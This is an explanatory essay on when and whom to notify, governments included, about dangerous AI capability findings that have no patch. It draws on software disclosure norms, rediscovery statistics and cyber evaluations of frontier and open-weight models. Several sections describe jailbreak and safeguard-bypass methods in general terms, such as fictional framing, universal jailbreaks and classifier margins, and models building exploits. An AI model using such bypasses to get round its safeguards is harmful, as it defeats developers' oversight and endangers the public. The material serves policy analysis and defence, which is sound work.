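# Notifying governments of dangerous AI capability findings when no fix exists

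## What a dangerous capability finding is, and what it means to have no fix

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. It may come from the model's developer, an outside evaluator, a government testing body, a rival company or an independent researcher. Many findings come from deliberate tests. Before releasing a new model, large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it tasks that a weapons maker or a criminal hacker would have to carry out, and record how far it gets.

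How to respond to an alarming result is much less settled than how to test for one. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) pointed out that companies were already running such evaluations, but that it was unclear what should follow a positive result. Their proposal, like several later ones, borrows from software security, where people who find a dangerous flaw have long kept it quiet for a while. The delay gives the product's maker time to repair it, but with AI models there is often no repair to wait for.

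### How disclosure works for an ordinary bug

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never meant to allow, such as reading other people's files. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker in private and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, has handled such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that the privacy is needed because knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the software have no way to remedy it.

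1. A finder discovers the flaw. It sits in a particular product, so the finder knows whose problem it is.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker, or if necessary to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker hears first because the maker knows the code and can change it.
3. Both sides observe an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy that commonly lasts a few months. The silence is worth keeping because somebody is working on a repair behind it.
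4. The maker writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and the finder confirms that it works. This supposes that the flaw can come out and leave a usable product behind.
5. Maker and finder publish. Attackers will read the announcement too, but by now users can protect themselves by installing the patch.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the routine differently, into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The embargo is the time between the report and the public announcement, so it has no phase of its own. Deployment comes last because a patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and most of them learn about it from the announcement. CERT/CC also allows for remedies other than a patch, such as advice or a workaround, so the routine is more flexible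 than the five steps suggest. It still depends on a vendor to receive the report, check it and give users something they can apply.

A dangerous capability finding may concern an ability of the model, a way around its safeguards, or a flaw the model has discovered in something else. The lack of a fix is a different problem in each case.

### A capability of the model

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can coach a novice through laboratory work that normally requires a trained virologist, diagnosing each failed attempt from the novice's description. The developer can't fix this by correcting a faulty line of code, because the ability comes from the model's skill at explaining experiments, which universities and drug companies would pay for.

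The best-documented account of how such an ability arises comes from computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests of a general-purpose model that their employer, Anthropic, had just announced. In one experiment, they gave models known flaws in the Firefox web browser and asked for working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at repairing flaws.

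One of their examples shows why the skills of finding and repairing bugs go together. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When a computer running OpenBSD received a message acknowledging a range of data, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible but never checked the start. That was harmless by itself. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if one number was both below one limit and above another. An attacker could meet these seemingly contradictory conditions by choosing an absurd starting value, because computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space and very large differences wrap around. Finding this bug takes patient reading, a guess about what might go wrong and a test of that guess, and a programmer who wanted to repair OpenBSD would need the same things in the same order.

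Carlini and colleagues work for the developer, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, interprets the trend the same way. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress, and it found a similar level of skill in a model from OpenAI. This evidence suggests that, in computer security at least, a developer who trained the ability away would probably damage much of what customers want, though it doesn't prove that a dangerous ability can never be removed. The argument is weaker for abilities that depend on a narrow body of facts, which a developer might in principle leave out of the training data.

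A capability differs from a bug in other ways that matter for disclosure. A bug is a departure from what the maker intended and has a location, whereas a capability is often the intended product in the wrong hands. A capability also comes in degrees, while a bug is either present or absent. A report that a model "can" write exploits therefore means little until the finder adds how often, at what cost and with how skilled a user. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD bug during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A defender would want to know both facts, but the usual bug report contains no equivalent of either.

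For a capability, "no fix" means that the ability stays in the model whatever the developer does. The developer can withhold the model, limit who may use it or add safeguards, but these measures only restrict access to the ability, and they last only as long as somebody maintains them.

### A way around the safeguards

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model which refuses to write code for breaking into a hospital's network will write it if the request is presented as a chapter of a detective novel. The developer can train its filters to catch that version, but they may still miss the same request presented as a school exam.

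These filters are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in unusual detail how they fail. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic adds a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are probably innocent. Some bypasses only get requests within this margin through, which gives an attacker little of use. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal bypass, the kind that worries developers most, unlocks a wide range of them. After one bypass technique was reported, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. This is close to a patch, but Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that making any model fully resistant is "probably impossible".

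A company has an interest in lowering expectations on this point, but government testing supports the claim. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although finding them took its experts longer than before for some models and some kinds of request. In 2026, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

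Whether jailbreaks count as findings with no fix is disputed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that a developer can usually repair a jailbreak once it knows of one, that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and that the main problem is the lack of a safe channel for reporting them. It recommends something close to ordinary disclosure, with a limited embargo followed by publication. This seems right for a single technique, because the developer can fix it and a short embargo gives it time to do so. But the article also mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. When there are that many, fixing one tells the public rather little about whether the model is safe, because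 the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks still has no fix.

How much a bypass of a safeguard matters also depends on what the underlying model can do. If it can do no more than free tools, an attacker gains little by getting through. A finder who reports a bypass therefore has to make a claim about capability as well, and one claim can be true without the other. This happened in June 2026, when the US government learned of a bypass and placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led the company to withdraw the model from all users until 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) covers the dispute.

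### A weakness in the outside world

Suppose a model reviews the control software of a water pump and finds that a certain sequence of signals switches the pump off without a password. The AI company that developed the model cannot change the pump. If the pump's maker is still in business, it can write a patch, and the five steps apply with the AI company as the finder. If the maker closed ten years ago, the water companies will have to replace the pumps or take them off the network.

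Even where a maker exists, the repair may be slow. When Carlini and colleagues published their account of Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. The researchers had thousands more flaws that they believed were serious. They were paying professionals to check each report by hand before sending it, to avoid overwhelming the outside maintainers, many of whom run open-source projects. In that situation, "no fix" means no fix yet, because there are too few people to write and check patches.

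The harder case is a weakness with no vendor to fix it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding the methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, which nobody can patch, so people who rely on the affected cryptography have to move to a different kind. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up that move.

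When a model discovers a weakness, the discovery is nearly always a capability finding too. After the pump is repaired, the model can still find flaws in other machines, and perhaps a competitor's model can too. The finder therefore has both the weakness and the capability to report, and the party who can repair the pump is rarely the one who should decide who gets to use the model.

### Who could be told

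People who find an ordinary bug rarely have to decide whom to tell, because the convention is to tell the maker first and the public last. An AI finding has at least four plausible recipients, and they can do quite different things with it.

The developer can act on the model faster than anyone else, by restricting access, strengthening safeguards or delaying a release. But often the developer made the finding itself and has to decide whether to tell outsiders.

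An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has done so since November 2023, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists its subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Institutes often see a model before the public does. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government and UK AISI were among those who tried to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. An institute has the staff to repeat a test and say whether a finding holds up, but it may have no power to do more. Kraprayoon and colleagues noted that CAISI's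 predecessor belonged to a standards agency rather than a regulator, and thought companies might therefore report to it more readily. But an institute that isn't part of a regulator also has to pass a serious finding on to somebody with more authority.

A specialist agency knows more about the hazard than about AI. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. For codes and ciphers, Britain has its National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre learned of the December discovery from its American partner through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid. When the facts needed to check a model's answer about a weapon are secret, an AI company may be unable to judge whether the answer is correct, but an agency that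 holds those facts can.

Public disclosure reaches most of the people who could defend themselves, but it also reaches the people who might attack them. When a vendor publishes a software bug, it can tell readers to install the patch. If a developer announces that a certain model can help make a weapon, most readers have no similar way to protect themselves, and would-be attackers learn which model to try. But hospitals and suppliers of synthetic DNA cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about.

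Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend giving defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, as much time as possible before the information becomes public. Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos Preview, which it released at first only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before models of similar ability became widely available. Keeping a finding private can therefore be useful even without a patch, but the finder has to know who is using the time to prepare and when they will have done enough, without a vendor's announcement to mark that point.

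When waiting for a patch makes no sense, the finder has to decide whom to tell and when, and separately how much detail to give. A one-line warning that a model gives real help with a certain kind of attack is fairly safe to share, but a sceptical official has little reason to believe it. The full test record would convince the official but might also serve as instructions.

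## Disclosure deadlines and how long silence can be justified

In software security, a deadline limits how long a vulnerability is kept secret, and most deadlines apply whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced such a deadline in October 2000, saying it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving the report. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this period, with some exceptions.

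Other organisations have chosen other periods. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, used a 90-day limit for years. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a stricter rule for the team on 13 November 2026. AI developers need policies too, because their models now find flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* differs sharply from OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, sets the longest fixed period in the table below.

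| Policy | Normal deadline | No patch by then | Attackers already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publishes anyway, but allows longer if a standard or core system has to change | Publishes sooner |
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a patch that came in time | Publishes, unless a patch is due within 14 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero's new rule, from Silvanovich | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Publishes anyway, with rare exceptions | Follows Google's separate policy |
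| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | May allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| OpenAI | None | Usually waits for the maker's consent, but may publish if the maker does not act | May publish |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | No extensions | 7 days |

Except under OpenAI's policy, a vendor without a patch usually gets at most two extra weeks. CERT/CC reasons that if no responsible body publishes a vulnerability, finders who lose patience will publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. Before Project Zero adopted its deadline, its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch by July 2025. It had extended the deadline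 in ten cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little short-term harm. Its reports usually cover one link in the chain of flaws that a real attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to supply the other links could probably have found a different way in. A patch also tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a few dozen bugs whose repairs are nearly ready, but it applies poorly to a dangerous capability in an AI model, because no patch is about to arrive and the model itself may supply the missing links.

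CERT/CC's exceptions don't settle how long to wait either. It publishes earlier when a threat is especially serious and later when the remedy requires a hard change, such as a new technical standard. A finding that a model can help someone make a weapon qualifies for both exceptions, because the threat is especially serious and nobody has an easy remedy.

### How AI shortened the deadlines in 2026

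In November 2026, two organisations cut their deadlines within three days of each other, and both gave AI as the reason. Silvanovich writes that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also work out from a patch, almost immediately, what it repairs. The details were therefore no longer secret during the extra 30 days Project Zero allowed for installing patches, so it dropped that period. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it has no time to negotiate over each one.

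Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar explanation for shortening its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45. The old deadline was based on the assumptions that patching happens at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same vulnerability. Anthropic no longer believes either, and it reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It will also take an unanswered report to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

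Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten its disclosure deadline in stages. They warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still learning to patch faster, and that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. Silvanovich accepts that delay still does some good in the short term.

Neither organisation has set the same deadline for every flaw. Anthropic says it will agree a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changing a technical specification. So the shorter deadlines apply least to the software flaws that most resemble a finding with no fix.

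### What silence buys and what it costs

When there is no patch to wait for, silence can only allow time for other protections, such as taking equipment off a network, watching for signs of an attack, moving to different cryptography, or screening customers more carefully. These measures take longer than a software update, and the people who have to carry them out often aren't among the few who know about the finding.

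The silence puts people outside that group at risk, because an attacker who finds the same thing will catch them unprepared. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, Government Technology quoted a critic who made this complaint, saying that waiting for the vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days.

A finder can reduce the harm of staying silent by releasing a little information early. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, would publish the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. The notice was mainly for companies that build someone else's component into their own products, such as a phone maker that uses another firm's chip, so that they could ask for the fix instead of waiting to hear about it. Willis argued that attackers would learn almost nothing, since everyone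 already assumes that complicated software has flaws.

That argument is weaker for AI capabilities. A notice can say that a phone chip has a flaw without revealing the details that matter. But a notice about a dangerous capability in a named model either omits the kind of danger, which leaves defenders little to act on, or states it and so reveals the main part of the finding.

The other compromise is to tell selected defenders in private. CERT/CC does this before publication for infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk and for people who can help with a solution. Project Zero normally refuses, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary decisions about who is included. When no fix exists, slower patches are not a concern, but leaks and arbitrary selection still are.

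Anthropic had to decide who to include in disclosures under Project Glasswing, the programme behind the limited release of Mythos Preview. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May 2026, and Quartz reported that partners could now share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. At the time, US lawmakers were objecting that limits on disclosure could hold back wider defence, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

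### How often someone else finds the same thing

Silence protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two 2017 studies estimated how soon that happens with software flaws, and their results differed widely.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon, examined more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that researches vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's report on the study, outsiders had independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year, and only 40% after fourteen. Such low rates favour secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and bugs live long enough, officials who review the government's secret flaws in good faith would seldom vote to reveal any.

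*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts how many flaws reported to the makers of products such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system had more than one independent discoverer. It opens with Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used cryptographic library that went unnoticed for three years until Google and a Finnish company found it within a few days of each other. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017) puts the overall share of flaws rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%. For Android, the share was already 13.9% after 60 days and 20% after 90.

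Much of the gap comes from which flaws each study examined. RAND's group had kept its discoveries private, and any flaw that was easy to find would soon have dropped out of the collection. Herr and his co-authors studied products that many researchers search at once, often with the same tools, so their sample leans towards flaws that are easier to find.

The age of a secret probably also matters, because a finder deciding whether to keep quiet has a new one. RAND's 5.7% describes a stockpile, which includes old flaws that have already survived for years. The rate was higher for new flaws: SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, or about 17% a year over that period. That is close to the other study's range.

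Both studies miss the most important case, an attacker who finds a flaw and uses it without publishing it or reporting it to the vendor. The true rate of rediscovery is therefore likely to be higher than either figure. Herr and his co-authors combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency was holding, and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate depends heavily on the size of the agency's collection, which outsiders can only guess.

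### How long silence pays

To turn these rates into periods of time, suppose that other people make the same discovery at a steady average rate of r times a year. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is then e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. The table illustrates this with three assumed rates: RAND's figure, the top of the range from Herr and his co-authors, and r = 2, for an AI capability that rival developers match in six months on average.

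| Assumed rate | 30 days | 90 days | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.057 | over 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| r = 0.2 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| r = 2 | 85% | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The risk that someone else rediscovers a finding before it is published depends only on the rediscovery rate multiplied by the time the finder stays silent. If the rate triples, the finder has to publish in a third of the time to keep the risk the same. Project Zero's planned move from 90 days to 30 would be about right if the rate had tripled, though Silvanovich gives no figure for the increase.

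The minimum chance of continued secrecy that makes silence worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. Let b be the harm that another month of quiet preparation prevents if the secret still holds, and let c be the harm that another month of public ignorance does if it doesn't. The finder usually can't tell whether the secret still holds and can only estimate the chance p that it does. Another month of silence is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently, when p is greater than c / (b + c).

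If b and c are equal, silence is justified for as long as the secret is more likely than not to hold. That period is about twelve years at RAND's rate, about three and a half years at r = 0.2, and about four months at r = 2. If ignorance does three times as much harm as preparation prevents, p has to stay above 75%, and the period at r = 2 falls to seven or eight weeks. If defenders are doing nothing, b is zero and silence isn't justified at all. For a finding with no patch, silence therefore makes sense only while defenders are using the time and the secret probably still holds.

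A graver danger does not call for a different date, because it raises b and c together and their ratio stays the same. Silvanovich also rejects severity as a guide to timing, arguing that it affects how much damage a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. In practice, Anthropic does take severity into account, giving software makers less time when a flaw is severe.

The steady rate is a simplification. At r = 0.2, only about 3% of bugs would be rediscovered within 60 days, but 13.9% of Android bugs were. Rediscoveries seem to cluster, perhaps because researchers take up the same tools and topics at the same time, so the first weeks are riskier than the table suggests.

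An AI capability can also stop being secret in two ways. Another developer may build a model with the same capability, or, if the original model has been released, a user may discover what it can do. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore easier to keep secret.

### How quickly other models catch up

The assumption that rivals need six months can be checked against tests of hacking ability. The most useful comparison is with open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the developers can't stop users from removing the safeguards.

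The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones. The institute gave models 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

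American government testers reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview. It scored 21% in a test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. In early July, it was therefore reasonable to think that models like GLM-5.2 would not match Mythos Preview for some time.

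Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came in August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the parameters for two weeks while it tested its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

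Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and "can build complete attacks" is a lower standard than "equals Mythos Preview". A broader index from the research organisation Epoch AI gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would predate Mythos Preview. But Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and a company that focuses on one ability can probably catch up on it sooner than on others.

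Together these tests put the lag at roughly four to seven months, so r = 2 is a fair guess for open-weight models and computer security. Competing closed models can catch up much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in the same month, though OpenAI could still control who used it. The lag is also less random than the formula assumes, because developers improve their models steadily. A finder can probably count on the first two or three months more than the table implies, and can hardly count on the eighth or ninth at all. These estimates may not apply to biology or nuclear weapons, and AISI warns against generalizing its results to other abilities.

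Secrecy also starts losing its value before the finder knows about the capability, because rivals begin to catch up when the capability first appears. An evaluator who discovers it three months after a model's release may have only a few weeks of useful secrecy left.

Defenders were partly using the time. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread. Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, it had reported 5,087 of them, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight.

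Silence can also continue because nobody ends it. In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's public count includes a hash for each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Outsiders can therefore see how many findings the company is withholding and for how long.

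Someone who finds a new hacking capability in a leading model can thus justify staying silent until about four months after the model first appeared, if defenders are at work during that time. Anyone who wants longer should be able to say which defenders need the extra time and what they will have finished by the end of it.

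## The threat of publication, and why AI evaluators can rarely use it

A disclosure deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. Software researchers spent years giving vendors reason to believe they would. Someone who finds a dangerous capability in an AI model, or a way around its safeguards, usually can't make the same threat.

### How publication became a threat

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for the maker to fix it. In the 1990s researchers did this on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes how the practice took hold. At first researchers reported flaws privately to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, and the companies called it "theoretical"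 and ignored it until somebody wrote an attack. The companies started making repairs only when researchers published everything. Schneier's economic explanation is that a flaw mostly hurts users, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, which publication makes worse.

A case from 1994 fits this account. A group called 8lgm had reported flaws to SCO, which sold a version of the Unix operating system. In *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, Klaus (1994) reports that an SCO employee admitted on the list that the company had had time to fix the flaws but hadn't. SCO started work on patches when 8lgm said it would publish.

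Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, doubted that publication helped. He wrote that he had seen no evidence of faster repairs. After talking to people at computer companies, he thought the main effect was that publication sometimes encouraged companies to release patches with less testing. In *full disclosure*, a list member who signed as der Mouse (1994) replied that people at those companies would give a one-sided view.

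Vendors continued to resist full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*). By then some researchers were offering vendors advance notice. In 2000 one who used the name rain forest puppy posted guidelines called RFPolicy to Bugtraq. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, version 2.0 gave a vendor five working days to reply to the finder. Coordinated disclosure grew out of such compromises, and Schneier thinks it works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

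### Whether publication speeds up repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the claim that Spafford doubted. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus's public vulnerability database to measure how publication changed the time vendors took to release a patch. For flaws still unpatched, publication raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

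The effect is large. If a vendor has a 1% chance of finishing the patch on any given day, users wait 100 days on average. Raising that chance to 2.5% cuts the average wait to 40 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they patched more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, so who publishes seems to matter too. The estimate probably includes more than the effect of publication, because some flaws become public when attackers are already using them, and a vendor would hurry in that case anyway.

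The 2010 study measures what happens after publication, but a deadline is meant to make vendors act before it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models that threat. In the model, a public body decides how long the vendor is safe from publication, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, so it typically releases later than would be best for everyone, and a shorter safe period pushes it to release sooner. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, which partly answers Spafford. Project Zero's low count of missed deadlines also suggests that the threat makes vendors patch sooner.

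In all of this work, the vendor chooses between patching now and patching later. The threat of publication can't speed up a patch when no patch is possible.

### Why the threat is weak for an AI model

Suppose an evaluator finds prompts that make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and the developer doesn't reply to the report. If the evaluator publishes the prompts, anyone can use them right away. The developer may block them within days, but it can't take back answers people have already saved, and the information remains in the model. The developer also knows that an evaluator who worries about chemical weapons is very unlikely to publish, so it can ignore the threat. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who favour more openness, agree that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post publicly.

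Publishing a software flaw carries a milder version of the same risk. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to record attacks, and found that attacks on a published flaw gradually increased, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced them. Publishing a dangerous capability that has no fix would invite a similar increase in misuse, with no patch to reduce it.

Publicity doesn't reliably get jailbreaks repaired, either. Computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that easy techniques still worked on the leading chatbots months after being discovered (Landymore, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*).

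The threat is also weak because developers control access to their models. A researcher can buy a copy of an ordinary program and attack it at home, but a closed AI model runs on the developer's computers. Asking it for weapons instructions breaks the usage policy, so the developer can close the account. Even well-connected evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. An evaluator who published against a developer's wishes could reasonably worry about being left out of the next round of tests.

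Many researchers have also signed away the right to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both handled jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes, which pay accepted researchers for findings but require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's cover every prompt, answer and finding. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, it isn't clear whether the researcher may warn the competitor.

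Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Software researchers were also ignored before Bugtraq, but they could respond by publishing. The two authors suspect that some developers avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help people who later sue them for negligence.

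Anthropic runs one much more open channel, for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5. Anyone may report without an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic set it up after the US government intervened over Fable 5 in June, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why cyber has an open channel and weapons don't. They may be right about the timing, but the difference also has a safety reason, because defenders can patch software after a cyberattack leaks, while a leaked weapon recipe stays useful.

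### What the law protects

People who test ordinary software are protected by companies' voluntary promises not to sue, established disclosure norms and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection, known as a safe harbour, for independent testing of AI.

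AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* distinguishes between legal and technical safe harbours. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, but only if they follow the company's disclosure policy and can justify their conduct afterwards. The developer can still suspend their accounts or slow down their requests, which a technical safe harbour is meant to prevent. A researcher who lost patience and published early would probably lose the legal protection, so a safe harbour makes it safer to look for flaws but not much safer to threaten publication.

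American law also leaves gaps in the protection of AI researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a general anti-hacking law. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office acknowledged that AI research lacked clear protection but granted no exemption for it. Research done for purposes other than security has the least protection. MSSP Alert reports that HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, has tried to fill the gap with a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. This private framework helps researchers only with developers who adopt it.

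California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. Those companies can't retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The list doesn't include the press, and the protection doesn't extend to outside evaluators because they aren't employees.

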